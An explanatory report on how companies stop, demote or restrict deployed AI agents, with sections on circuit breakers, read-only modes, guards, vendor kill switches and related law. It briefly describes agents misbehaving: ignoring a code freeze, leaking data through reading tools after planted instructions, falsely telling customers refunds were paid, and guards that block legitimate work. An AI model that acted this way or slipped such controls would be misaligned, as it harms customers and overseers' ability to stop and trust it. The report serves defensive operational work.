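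Caps on model spending often act late, because nobody knows the full cost of a response until it ends. AWS's gateway estimates the input before forwarding a request and records the actual total afterwards, so spending can exceed the limit in the meantime. In Kamino's published log of a test with a limit of 300 tokens a minute, three calls of about 210 tokens each succeeded before the gateway refused the fourth. According to the cloud vendor Tenki, the session cap in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also lets a response in progress finish.

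A single agent usually overspends its cap by only a small amount. But if 200 agents share a cap and each has a 50-cent response under way when they reach it, they spend another $100. An account-wide cap at the model provider could lag further if the provider updates its totals only periodically, and some settings labelled as budgets may just send a warning. An operator can check whether a cap stops spending promptly by setting a very low one on a test account and trying to exceed it.

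Stories of runaway bills are weak evidence of how often agents overspend. tianpan.co describes an agent that repeated nearly the same call for six hours, and AWS's launch post describes one that retried a failing tool all night, but neither names a company. Two widely repeated stories, about a $47,000 bill over eleven days and a Claude Code agent stuck in a loop in 2025, are best treated as unconfirmed. The first is still useful for checking a set of limits. Spending $47,000 in eleven days averages only about $3 a minute, which a large company's rate limit could easily allow, but at that rate a daily cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent in under six hours.

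### Who may reset the breaker

A half-open breaker works well for a failing server, because a trial call shows whether the server has recovered and costs little if it hasn't. It doesn't work for the refund agent. The trial pays somebody $80, and a wrong refund succeeds just as a right one does. The breaker then closes and the runaway continues. With Microsoft's default wait of five seconds, the agent would pay refunds for about 25 seconds, pause for five and start again:

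```
no breaker:          3,600 refunds an hour × $80 = $288,000 an hour
automatic reset:     3,000 refunds an hour × $80 = $240,000 an hour
reset by a person:      25 refunds in all  × $80 =   $2,000 in all
```

A longer timer slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Even if the breaker reset only after an hour each time, the agent would pay out about $2,000 an hour until somebody intervened. Automatic resetting is reasonable for order look-ups and other actions without side effects, where the breaker mainly prevents overload. For payments, deletions and messages to customers, a person should decide whether to reset the breaker.

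For ordinary software, *Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip and reset breakers, and that the software log every change of state. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* also recommends letting administrators force a breaker open or closed. For an agent, opening and closing the breaker should require different permissions. Anyone on duty should be able to open it, since opening it by mistake only creates a queue for staff. Closing it should require someone who has reviewed the refunds that tripped it and can explain them, and perhaps a second person from finance if the sums are large.

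The agent must not have credentials that can reset the breaker or raise its threshold. The breaker's state also has to survive a restart. If the program keeps the count only in memory, a supervisor process that restarts the program will also close the breaker, letting the agent resume without anyone deciding that it should.

Before closing the breaker, staff should check for blocked requests waiting in a queue. Microsoft describes breakers that record blocked requests and replay them once the service recovers, and Three Dots Labs notes that messages pile up while a breaker is open. Replaying is useful for orders that a broken server couldn't accept. But after 20 minutes of the refund runaway, the queue would hold 1,200 refunds worth $96,000, most of them wrong. Staff have to check or discard them first, and deal with any refund that the trip interrupted halfway.

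Staff also need to check the first refunds after a reset against the orders, since a success message from the payment company doesn't show that the customer was owed the money. They could use a threshold of three or four until they have checked enough refunds to trust the repair, or let the agent draft refunds for an employee to send.

If a false trip happens at night and nobody with permission to reset the breaker is available, customers wait until morning for their money, which is usually acceptable. An agent that blocks stolen bank cards can't be left off overnight, so its operator needs someone on call who can reset the breaker. An employee who has seen 45 false trips in a year may well reset the breaker the next time without checking why it tripped, which is another reason for the retailer to choose 30.

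## Can an agent be cut back to reading or drafting instead of being shut down?

While the retailer's breaker is open, its agent can still look up orders and draft refunds for employees to send. *Demotion* means reducing an agent's permissions in this way instead of switching it off.

### From acting alone to off

The research firm Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. Adding "off" gives the operator five settings, and each step down removes a permission.

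| Setting | Permission removed | What happens to a refund for a broken kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | None | The agent pays $60 and e-mails the customer |
| Acts after approval | Making a change before a person agrees to it | The agent requests the refund, an employee approves it, and the agent's software pays |
| Drafts only | Making any change, even an approved one | The agent fills in a refund form, and an employee pays under her own login |
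| Reads only | Proposing changes | The agent finds the order and summarises it for an employee |
| Off | Reading records and producing text | An employee does everything |

An employee checks the refund under both approval and drafting, but with approval, the agent's software still holds a working payment key. A bug in the approval step can therefore pay the refund too early. In Khan's tests, some actions ran while approval was still pending. Drafting prevents such a bug from triggering a payment because the agent's software has no payment key.

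The operator can choose a different setting for each tool. The retailer might limit the agent to drafting refunds but still let it answer questions about deliveries on its own.

### Taking the permission away

Adding "only draft refunds" to an agent's instructions removes none of its permissions, though it seems to be the quickest way to demote the agent. A declared code freeze did not stop Replit's agent, for example. Staff can check a demotion by trying a harmless write with the agent's own credentials. If the write succeeds, the agent can still make changes.

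Staff can enforce the demotion by replacing the agent's credentials with read-only ones. This requires the agent to have its own identity with task-specific permissions, an arrangement Jim Sherlock of ProCircular told IT Brew he favours. Staff also have to cancel the old credentials, including tokens already issued, which Okta's kill switch leaves valid. It is best to create and test the read-only credentials before an emergency.

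Staff can also remove the agent's tools for making changes. *How to Stop My Agent from Getting Me Fired* (Chambers) describes an AWS developer's agent that can read his e-mail and Slack messages through servers that also offer tools for sending them. Disconnecting those servers would stop the agent from reading messages too, so the orchestrator should allow a short list of reading tools and refuse everything else. A list of forbidden tools would miss any sending tool that a server's owner added later.

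A list of allowed tools can't control how the agent uses them. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on software that enforces finer rules, examined 212 attacks that misused tools the agent needed for its task. A plain list would have blocked 32% of them, and Sapien's rules blocked 65%.

The third method is to queue every change the agent requests until another program or a person decides whether to carry it out.

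### GitHub's separate writer

GitHub's Agentic Workflows use such a queue all the time, so an agent there never starts with permission to write. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. The agent reads the project through a read-only connection. If it requests a change, such as a new bug report, a separate server only records the request.
2. After the agent exits, other programs drop any kind of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, moderate the text and remove secrets such as passwords.
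3. A separate job then makes the changes that remain. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a job with permission to write issues creates the bug report.

The queue also limits volume. By default, the agent can create one issue per run, and an author could allow, say, three proposed code changes. GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the project. Such an agent could still request a misleading bug report, which the writer might publish if the report passed the filters.

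This separation doesn't guarantee that a person sees the change. GitHub's documentation says that some outputs may publish text or merge code automatically, depending on the settings. The author can require a manual review before sensitive changes, or limit the agent to drafting by turning on a "staged" mode, which produces previews without changing anything.

The retailer's customers expect answers during a conversation, so its writer would have to handle each refund as it arrived, without waiting for the agent to finish. The agent could then mislead customers about whether a refund had gone through. In GitHub's system, the agent receives an identifier confirming that the server has recorded the request, which doesn't mean that the change has happened. If the refund tool returned only "success", the agent would probably tell the customer that her money was on its way. The tool should instead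 report that the refund is unpaid and awaiting an employee's review.

### Is a read-only agent safe?

An agent that can't change anything can still leak what it reads. GitHub warns that an agent with command-line tools could search configuration files, keys and logs for secrets if someone planted instructions for it. The agent could then upload the secrets to the web or hide them in a public comment. GitHub therefore keeps its access keys outside the agent's environment and puts the agent behind a firewall.

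Opening a web page can leak data, because the address itself can contain the data. *Sapien* often leaves reading tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate exploration. One attack in a standard benchmark only asks the agent to visit an address chosen by the attacker, and *Sapien*'s rules allow it. A read-only setting should therefore also limit which records the agent can read and which sites it can contact. The retailer could give the agent access only to the orders of the customer it is talking to.

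Some actions that look like reading also change things. Opening a link in an e-mail may confirm a booking or cancel a subscription, and a stock look-up may reserve the item for ten minutes. Whoever sorts an agent's tools into "read" and "write" has to check what each tool does, because its name may be misleading.

A read-only agent can still make false promises to customers, just as an agent can when its refund tool is off. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on a guard that checks agents' tool calls, reports 289 test attacks that succeeded despite the guard. The guard let through no call that changed anything in these attacks. In 131 of them the agent only read data, and in the other 158 it made no permitted call. In the medical tests, the guard stopped all direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, but attacks in the other categories succeeded 21% to 37% of the time.

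An employee reviews each draft and may catch the mistake. But Gartner warns that people may trust inaccurate advice because a machine produced it, and that approvals get worse under time pressure and fatigue. The retailer's reviewers would soon be short of time.

### A queue that only grows

The retailer's agent handles ten refunds every five minutes, or 120 an hour. Suppose it also makes 180 other changes an hour, such as issuing vouchers and correcting addresses. If it is cut back to drafting, all 300 become drafts, and five reviewers who can each check 20 an hour will get through only 100 of them.

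```
drafts arriving               300 an hour
drafts reviewed     5 × 20 =  100 an hour
added to the queue            200 an hour
waiting after eight hours   1,600 drafts, or 16 hours of work for all five
```

A customer whose draft arrived at the end of the first eight-hour shift would wait two more working days. If drafts kept arriving at this rate during working hours, a customer whose draft arrived at the end of the second shift would wait four. Some customers would write again, and the agent would draft a second refund for the same kettle. The agent might appear to be working normally even though most customers were waiting days for their refunds.

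The reviewers could clear the queue by spending one minute on each draft instead of three, but they would miss more mistakes. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes in three minutes but only half in one. The number of wrong drafts getting through would then rise from one an hour to seven or eight.

The retailer would need 15 reviewers to keep up at the careful pace. With five, it has to reduce the number of drafts, for example by having the agent draft only refunds, not vouchers or address changes. That leaves 120 drafts an hour, which six reviewers could handle. It could also send some customers to a form that gives an honest estimate of the wait.

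A second model could choose which drafts need a person, but *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that one model acting as a judge held back 78% of the agents' calls while cutting successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. At that rate, reviewers would receive 234 of the 300 drafts. Another judge held back only 12%, which would be 36 drafts, but it clearly reduced attacks in only one of the three settings where attacks could succeed. These judges were screening for attacks, so they might do better or worse on ordinary refund mistakes.

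### Correcting one action at a time

In November 2026, the security company Check Point argued that correcting an agent is often enough, without restricting its permissions or stopping it, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. Check Point calls the kill switch a last resort and says that agents go wrong far more often because they pursue a task too single-mindedly than because an attacker has taken control. For example, an agent that meets an obstacle may use a tool it shouldn't or delete files. Check Point proposes comparing each planned action with the original task, blocking dangerous actions and suggesting a safe way to continue.

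In an example from the toolkit Strands Agents, an agent drafts an e-mail containing a customer's full account number and exact balance. A check triggers an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amounts, and the agent's second draft goes out. Stopping the agent would have been much more disruptive than having it write another draft.

Check Point says that in its own experiments, suggesting a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. ETN's report gives no figures and describes a research experiment, not a product test. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result. In December, it announced that it had integrated its technology with Amazon's agent platform (Gibson, 2026, *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

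Airlock Digital, another seller of such controls, claims that simply blocking an action can lead an agent to try something riskier, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026). This is plausible, since models often try another route when blocked, but the announcement includes no measurements.

University researchers have found some support for correcting agents. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where an agent's data comes from, blocks unsafe actions and tells the agent how to proceed. On one benchmark, agents using it completed more tasks than unprotected ones, and no attack succeeded. The researchers were testing their own system, but unlike Check Point, they weren't selling it to companies.

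A guard that often blocks legitimate actions can do much of the damage of a shutdown. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under attack, compared two guards. One blocked 7% of the changes that agents attempted, and agents still reached a safe outcome in 100 of the 109 conversations with a block. The other blocked 32%, and agents reached a safe outcome in only 65% of the conversations with a block. In 101 legitimate conversations, this second guard never approved an action that it should have allowed, and 100 of those conversations failed. *LEANGUARD* also cut the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed from 60% to 24% across six fields.

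Correction also fails when the action matches the task but the agent has the wrong information. If the order look-up returns another customer's record, a refund based on it still looks like what the user asked for.

### When to stop the whole agent

Straiker, a company that sells kill switches, says blocking one action may not be enough when an attacker has compromised the agent. Check Point agrees about compromised agents and says the stop has to be automatic because people react too slowly. Explaining why an action was blocked could even help the attacker by revealing which attempts fail and what the guard will accept.

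An over-eager agent and a hijacked one may look the same when an action is first blocked. If the action has an obvious innocent explanation, it seems reasonable to correct the agent once, then stop it if it tries another way to reach the same forbidden result. An action unrelated to the user's request, such as sending customer records to an unknown address, should trigger an immediate stop.

CrowdStrike began selling a switch for misbehaving agents on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The switch ends the agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. His objection applies at least as much to correction,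 which requires the guard to judge every action.

For the retailer, the choice could look like this:

| What staff know | First response |
|---|---|
| Refund amounts are wrong for a known reason, and look-ups and messages are correct | Let the agent only draft refunds |
| Look-ups return other customers' records | Turn the agent off, since reading is the fault |
| The agent makes false promises to customers | Remove it from the chat; it may still help employees find orders |
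| Someone may have hijacked the agent | Turn it off and revoke its credentials |
| Nobody knows the cause, and the agent could do serious harm | Turn it off until staff know more |

Even in the first case, staff should demote the agent only if they can enforce the restriction outside the model and have enough reviewers. If either is missing, they should turn refunds off completely.

There is little public evidence of how often companies cut an agent back instead of shutting it down. Gartner predicted in May 2026 that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents. The forecast combines demotion with permanent removal, and the announcement names no company that has done either. A month earlier, Gartner (2026) had predicted that work with many approvals would be among the first that companies hand over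 to agents. Both predictions could come true if companies remove the approvals first and restore them after something goes wrong.

### Giving the permissions back

An agent can return from a demotion in stages, just as it can after a full stop. FeatBit's *How to Control AI Agents in Production with Feature Flags* describes an agent moving from drafting to acting with approval, then to acting alone on one narrow kind of work. The retailer could let its agent pay small refunds alone while staff still approve large ones.

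The drafts provide evidence for this decision. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 drafts in a row, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided that the reviewers notice every mistake and that future requests are similar. If they notice only half of the mistakes, the retailer can be equally confident only that fewer than 2% are wrong. The retailer can measure the share they notice by adding some deliberately wrong drafts, which pay out no money if approved, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

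Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing the decision by a set date. Otherwise, the temporary restriction may last for months while the retailer pays for both the agent and the people who check it. Some permissions shouldn't be restored at all. An opinion article in TechInformed argues that failures often result from excessive privileges, so using a kill switch treats a permissions problem as a behaviour problem. If the agent never needed to refund more than $200, the retailer can let it issue refunds again with that limit built into the payment credentials.

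## Who controls the switch: the platform vendor or the customer?

The retailer can build a refund limit into its payment key only if it controls that key. Many companies instead rent an agent from a vendor, which runs it on its own servers and buys the model from a third company. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut off such an agent. In practice, both can usually stop some part of the system, and so can several other parties.

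Suppose the small shop rents its refund agent this way:

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot see or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, for one account or for everybody | Whether a refund is owed; agents that use another provider's model |
| Agent platform | One agent, one customer's agents or all of them | The shop's reasons for unusual activity; agents that run elsewhere |
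| Maker of a connected application, such as the payment company | The agent's access to that application | The conversation, and what the agent does in other applications |
| The shop's administrator | Whatever the platform's settings allow, plus any keys the shop owns | The vendor's servers; the same fault at other customers |
| End user | One conversation | Everything else |

The end user's switch has the narrowest scope. Slack, the workplace chat service, shows a stop button while an agent is working, and according to Slack's *Agent sessions*, each session covers a single thread. Slack doesn't run the agents that other companies connect to it, so the button presumably depends on the agent's own software to stop the work. A shop customer who sees a wrong refund going through can close the chat, but closing it won't reverse the payment.

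None of the five has all the information. The payment company may notice first that refunds have tripled, but only the shop knows that it recalled a faulty kettle that morning.

### What an administrator can switch off

The shop's administrator depends on the controls the platform offers. Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow all document some controls, which differ more than their names suggest.

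| Control | Who or what operates it | What it blocks | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, in the Microsoft 365 admin center | An administrator | The agent, for the whole organisation | No time given |
| Quarantine, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio | One of three kinds of administrator | All use of the agent | No time given |
| Deactivate, in Salesforce's Agentforce | A developer or administrator | The agent, for its users | No time given |
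| Agent Kill Switch, in Salesforce's MuleSoft | A person who has reviewed a warning | The agent's access to protected models | "Instantly", according to MuleSoft |
| Trigger kill switch, in ServiceNow | A job that runs once a day | New runs from one trigger | The third day of trouble, if someone has enabled it |
| Policy kill switch, in ServiceNow's AI Control Tower | A person, or a rule with a threshold | One session, device, agent or model, or everything | When the policy reaches the checkpoint |

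Companies manage the agents in their Agent 365 registry through the Microsoft 365 admin center. Administrators can install an agent for chosen users or groups, but a block applies to the entire organisation. Which products the block covers depends on how the agent was built. Blocking an agent made in Copilot Studio affects it in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products, whereas blocking one made in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry only affects it in Copilot Chat. If a shop's Foundry agent also answered customers on a website, it would presumably continue to do so after being blocked.

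The same page offers deletion, which would be a bad emergency stop. It is irreversible and erases the agent's files, which staff may need to work out what went wrong.

Copilot Studio's quarantine leaves the agent visible but unusable. Microsoft restricts it to global, AI and Power Platform administrators, who send the command through an API. They need the agent and environment IDs and a registered application with the right permission, so they should prepare and test the script in advance. The quarantine doesn't work on older "classic" chatbots. The API still returns "200 OK", the standard web code for success, but the chatbot stays available, so an administrator who relied on that reply would wrongly believe she had stopped it.

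Salesforce's *agent deactivate* describes an Agentforce command that makes an agent unavailable to its users. Salesforce's *Manage an Agent with Agentforce DX* explains that staff can also deactivate an agent from a code editor. But they must deactivate the agent before adding or removing a topic or an action. To remove only the refund action, the shop must first take the whole agent offline, unless somebody built a condition into that action beforehand.

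Salesforce's integration product, MuleSoft, works at a gateway between agents and their models. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that flags suspicious behaviour and another that cuts a flagged agent off from the model. A person must review the warning before an agent is quarantined. Staff must apply the second policy separately to every route to a model, and an agent with one unprotected route can still reach a model through it. The feature is available only on gateways that the customer manages.

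ServiceNow sells business software in which an agent can start automatically when a record, such as a support ticket, meets a condition. A badly written condition can start the agent on the same ticket again and again. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a control for this fault, with a default threshold of five starts per record per day on at least 25 records. On the third consecutive day, the control can disable the trigger. By then the agent has run at least 375 times:

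```
25 records × 5 starts × 3 days = 375 runs
```

By default, the control only sends warning e-mails. An administrator has to change it to "enforce" mode before it will disable anything. A trigger could start the agent 1,000 times on each of 24 records, or pay 10,000 wrong refunds on 10,000 different records, without reaching the threshold. Despite its name, the control is mainly a safeguard against wasted charges, not an emergency stop.

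ServiceNow's AI Control Tower comes much closer to one. According to the *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025, updated in 2026), the product can deactivate ServiceNow's own agents and those on two Amazon services, with limited support for Google's Vertex AI. It can also revoke agents' session tokens through Okta, whose own switch is manual. The product can discover agents on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms, but the notes don't list either platform among those where it can deactivate agents. These capabilities are much narrower than the claim on stage that it could stop any agent in the enterprise.

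In a newer version, which ServiceNow labels an "MVP" (a first, minimal release), the kill switch is one more policy. The central system sends policies to every connected checkpoint, which applies them locally. This is fast and should keep working through a short outage of the central system, but a checkpoint that is offline when staff use the switch may still apply the old policy.

It is harder to establish whether any of these controls stops work already under way. Microsoft and Salesforce describe the effect as making the agent unavailable to users, which could leave an unattended task running until it finishes. In ServiceNow, turning an agent's status off prevents new runs, and staff cancel current ones separately. The status may also be misleading. In a forum thread, *How to deactivate AI Agent*, one user reports that an agent still showed as active after he had switched it off and saved,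 and another replies that the settings page doesn't always update the version that is running. One thread doesn't show how common the fault is, but an administrator can easily test the switch by giving the agent a long, harmless task, turning it off halfway through and seeing when the last action arrives.

### Salesloft Drift: hundreds of customers cut off at once

Vendors hold larger switches than these, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how they use them. Salesloft makes Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts through access tokens. Attackers stole those tokens and used them to copy customers' records. Google's threat researchers found that the copying ran from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August, and estimated that it might have affected more than 700 organisations.

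On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Customers got no warning, which was right, because a warning would have given the thieves more time. Salesloft told customers that it had found a security problem, asked their administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, and said that those who hadn't connected the two products were unaffected.

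That reassurance was wrong. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for other Drift connections, including a few that gave access to e-mail accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce then disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products, so companies that used Salesloft but had never used Drift lost their connections too. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September after about three days' notice, and the chatbots disappeared from customers' websites. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft connections on 7 September but kept Drift disconnected.

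The vendors could do in one step what more than 700 administrators would have done at different speeds, if they had known about the theft at all. But the vendors didn't take that step until 12 days after the copying began. The attackers had also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services, which only the customers could cancel.

### Claude Fable 5: a few hours' warning at most

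On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*.

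Anthropic told customers that it had to disable both models for everyone, but that its other models would keep working. It said it believed the order was a misunderstanding and apologised, but could give no date for the models' return. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time. Because it had no switch that could block users by nationality, an order that covered one group cut off all users from both models. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that check nationality.

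The department lifted the order on 30 June. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces Anthropic's notice that it would begin restoring access the next day. An agent that could use only Fable 5 therefore couldn't work for about 18 days, and its operator had no say in the decision.

An agent with a fallback model would have kept running. The shop should probably set one up and test it, because a different model may handle refunds differently. The shop then also needs its own switch in the orchestrator or at the gateway, since cutting off one model would no longer stop a faulty agent.

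### Cursor: a cutoff that didn't happen

OpenAI gave far more warning when it decided to withdraw from Cursor, a coding tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, since Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia report that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, which may explain why it acted within weeks of the purchase.

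Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of users' traffic and that his team had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). The 5% is an average, and some developers relied on OpenAI for everything.

Those developers could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would still have stopped working, including background agents, automations and Cursor's command-line tool. Chat would have kept working, but agents that run unattended, which a company is least likely to be watching when they fail, would have lost OpenAI's models. OpenAI also said it wouldn't supply future models under the old contract, so that part of the break took effect immediately.

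The rest of the cutoff never took effect. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI extended access past 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Under the agreement, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, gets OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX may use them. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the deal as a reversal. A company that spent October moving its agents to another model turned out not to have needed to, but it couldn't have known that at the time.

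Even routinely retiring a model can stop an agent that nobody has updated. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and several related models for developers on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) calls six months the usual notice and warns that OpenAI won't redirect requests to a newer model. An agent that still requests GPT-5 after 11 December gets an error.

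### Who should decide?

The best argument for letting the vendor control the switch is that the vendor sees many customers at once. It can notice when the same three odd requests, which would look like noise at one company, appear at 700 and suggest an attack. It can also use the switch for all of those customers before most administrators have read the warning.

The customer knows what will break when its agents stop. If the vendor turns off all of a shop's refund agents on a Sunday morning, the shop has a backlog of refund requests on Monday. If a bank uses the same platform to block stolen cards, a shutdown means its customers lose money within minutes. The vendor probably can't tell from its logs which of these situations a customer is in, and it won't cover the resulting losses unless the contract requires it to.

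Neither side's incentives are entirely good. A vendor may hesitate to announce a fault that embarrasses it, and it may also threaten to stop a service over a commercial dispute, as in the Cursor case. A customer may want to keep a profitable agent running even if it harms strangers, for example by sending thousands of unwanted e-mails.

A sensible rule would let either the vendor or the customer stop the agent, but require both to agree before it restarts. The vendor would confirm that its part is fixed, and the customer would confirm that it has dealt with the half-finished tasks and wants the agent back. Because this makes stopping easier than restarting, it suits an agent that handles refunds better than one that blocks cards. The bank would need a second system ready to take over before it agreed to this.

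*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies should be able to revoke one agent's keys without touching anything else. This would settle many of the disputes, since stopping a single agent disrupts little for the other side. It wouldn't have helped with Drift, where nobody knew for the first week how many connections the attackers had.

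### Terms to put in the contract

Large customers can negotiate these points, while a small shop mostly has to compare the standard terms of several vendors.

The shop should first ask for advance notice of changes that the vendor plans, such as retiring a model or leaving a partnership. The notice period should be at least as long as the shop needs to test a replacement. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed 76 days, and OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, so a request for 90 days seems reasonable. The vendor should also pass on any notice from its own model provider, because the shop has no contract with that provider and may otherwise learn of the change when the agent fails.

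No vendor can promise advance notice in every case, so the contract should list the exceptions: a court or government order, an attack in progress, and serious harm to other people. A clause that permits suspension "for any security reason" would cover almost anything. The contract should also require the vendor to stop only what is necessary in the emergency, to tell the shop within, say, 15 minutes what it has stopped and why, and to hand over the records of unfinished tasks.

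Response times matter when the shop wants a stop and only the vendor can carry it out. Support contracts often promise a first reply within a few hours. For the larger retailer's runaway agent, which pays an $80 refund every second, that is far too slow:

```
60 refunds a minute × $80  =     $4,800 a minute
vendor acts after 4 hours  = $1,152,000
retailer acts in 5 minutes =    $24,000
```

A promise of four hours therefore gives the retailer little protection, and even 15 minutes would cost $72,000. The retailer needs a switch that works without the vendor, and the simplest way to get one is to own the account at the payment company. The retailer can then give the vendor's agent a separate key with its own limits and cancel that key when necessary. This works even when the vendor's support line is busy or the vendor itself is the problem. The same arrangement works for the e-mail service.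 If the vendor insists on using its own accounts for both, the retailer has no independent way to stop the agent.

A customer may own a switch that doesn't work. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, and the 79% may include companies that have a switch but haven't tested it. A contract can help by giving the customer the right to rehearse a stop on the live system once or twice a year.

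The last term should require the vendor to confirm that the order took effect, not just that the vendor received it. The "200 OK" that Microsoft returns for a classic chatbot shows why. A useful confirmation gives the time of the agent's last tool call, the number of tasks it left unfinished and any credentials that remain valid. The shop can then compare the time of the last call with the payment company's records.

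### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a legal right to a stop button. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must ensure that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Those people normally work for the customer, so the customer must have a working stop even when the vendor runs the software. The supplier either builds the control in or specifies what the customer must add.

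The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties. The reported start date is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and judging whether a person should get credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

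A refund agent is on neither list. If the shop used the same agent to sort applications for warehouse jobs, Article 14 would probably apply. Article 55 of the Act covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to TechRadar's article, it requires continuous risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, but does not mention a stop button.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the final decision to the Department of Homeland Security rather than the vendor or the customer. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The department could order a developer to slow a model down, restrict access to it or shut it off after an incident that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, and after certain attempts by a model to escape control. Tom's Hardware reports fines of up to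 $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it apparently wouldn't have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face that its sponsors cite. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in.

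The sponsors' other example is Fable 5. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut it down. The bill would at least allow a milder first step than switching the model off for every customer, such as limiting its speed.

The law covers only developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. The retailer's agent, which could lose $288,000 an hour, would need two weeks to do $100 million of damage. The law would affect an ordinary company only as a customer, when the model it used stopped. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more exposed because many of them are likely to depend on the same few models.

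Two more House bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and best practices for controlling agents. It comes closest of the American proposals to addressing the shop's problem, although the institute's standards are usually voluntary. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. Congress appears not to have passed any of these bills by early December, and any it doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

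The UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent people from building or misusing them abroad. This is a fair objection to a national switch for models, but it doesn't apply to whether a company should be able to stop its own agent.

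| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the shop's refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the agent takes on a high-risk use |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Only indirectly, if the government stops the model |
| US Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Perhaps, through standards for agents |
| UK kill-switch amendment | Rejected | No |

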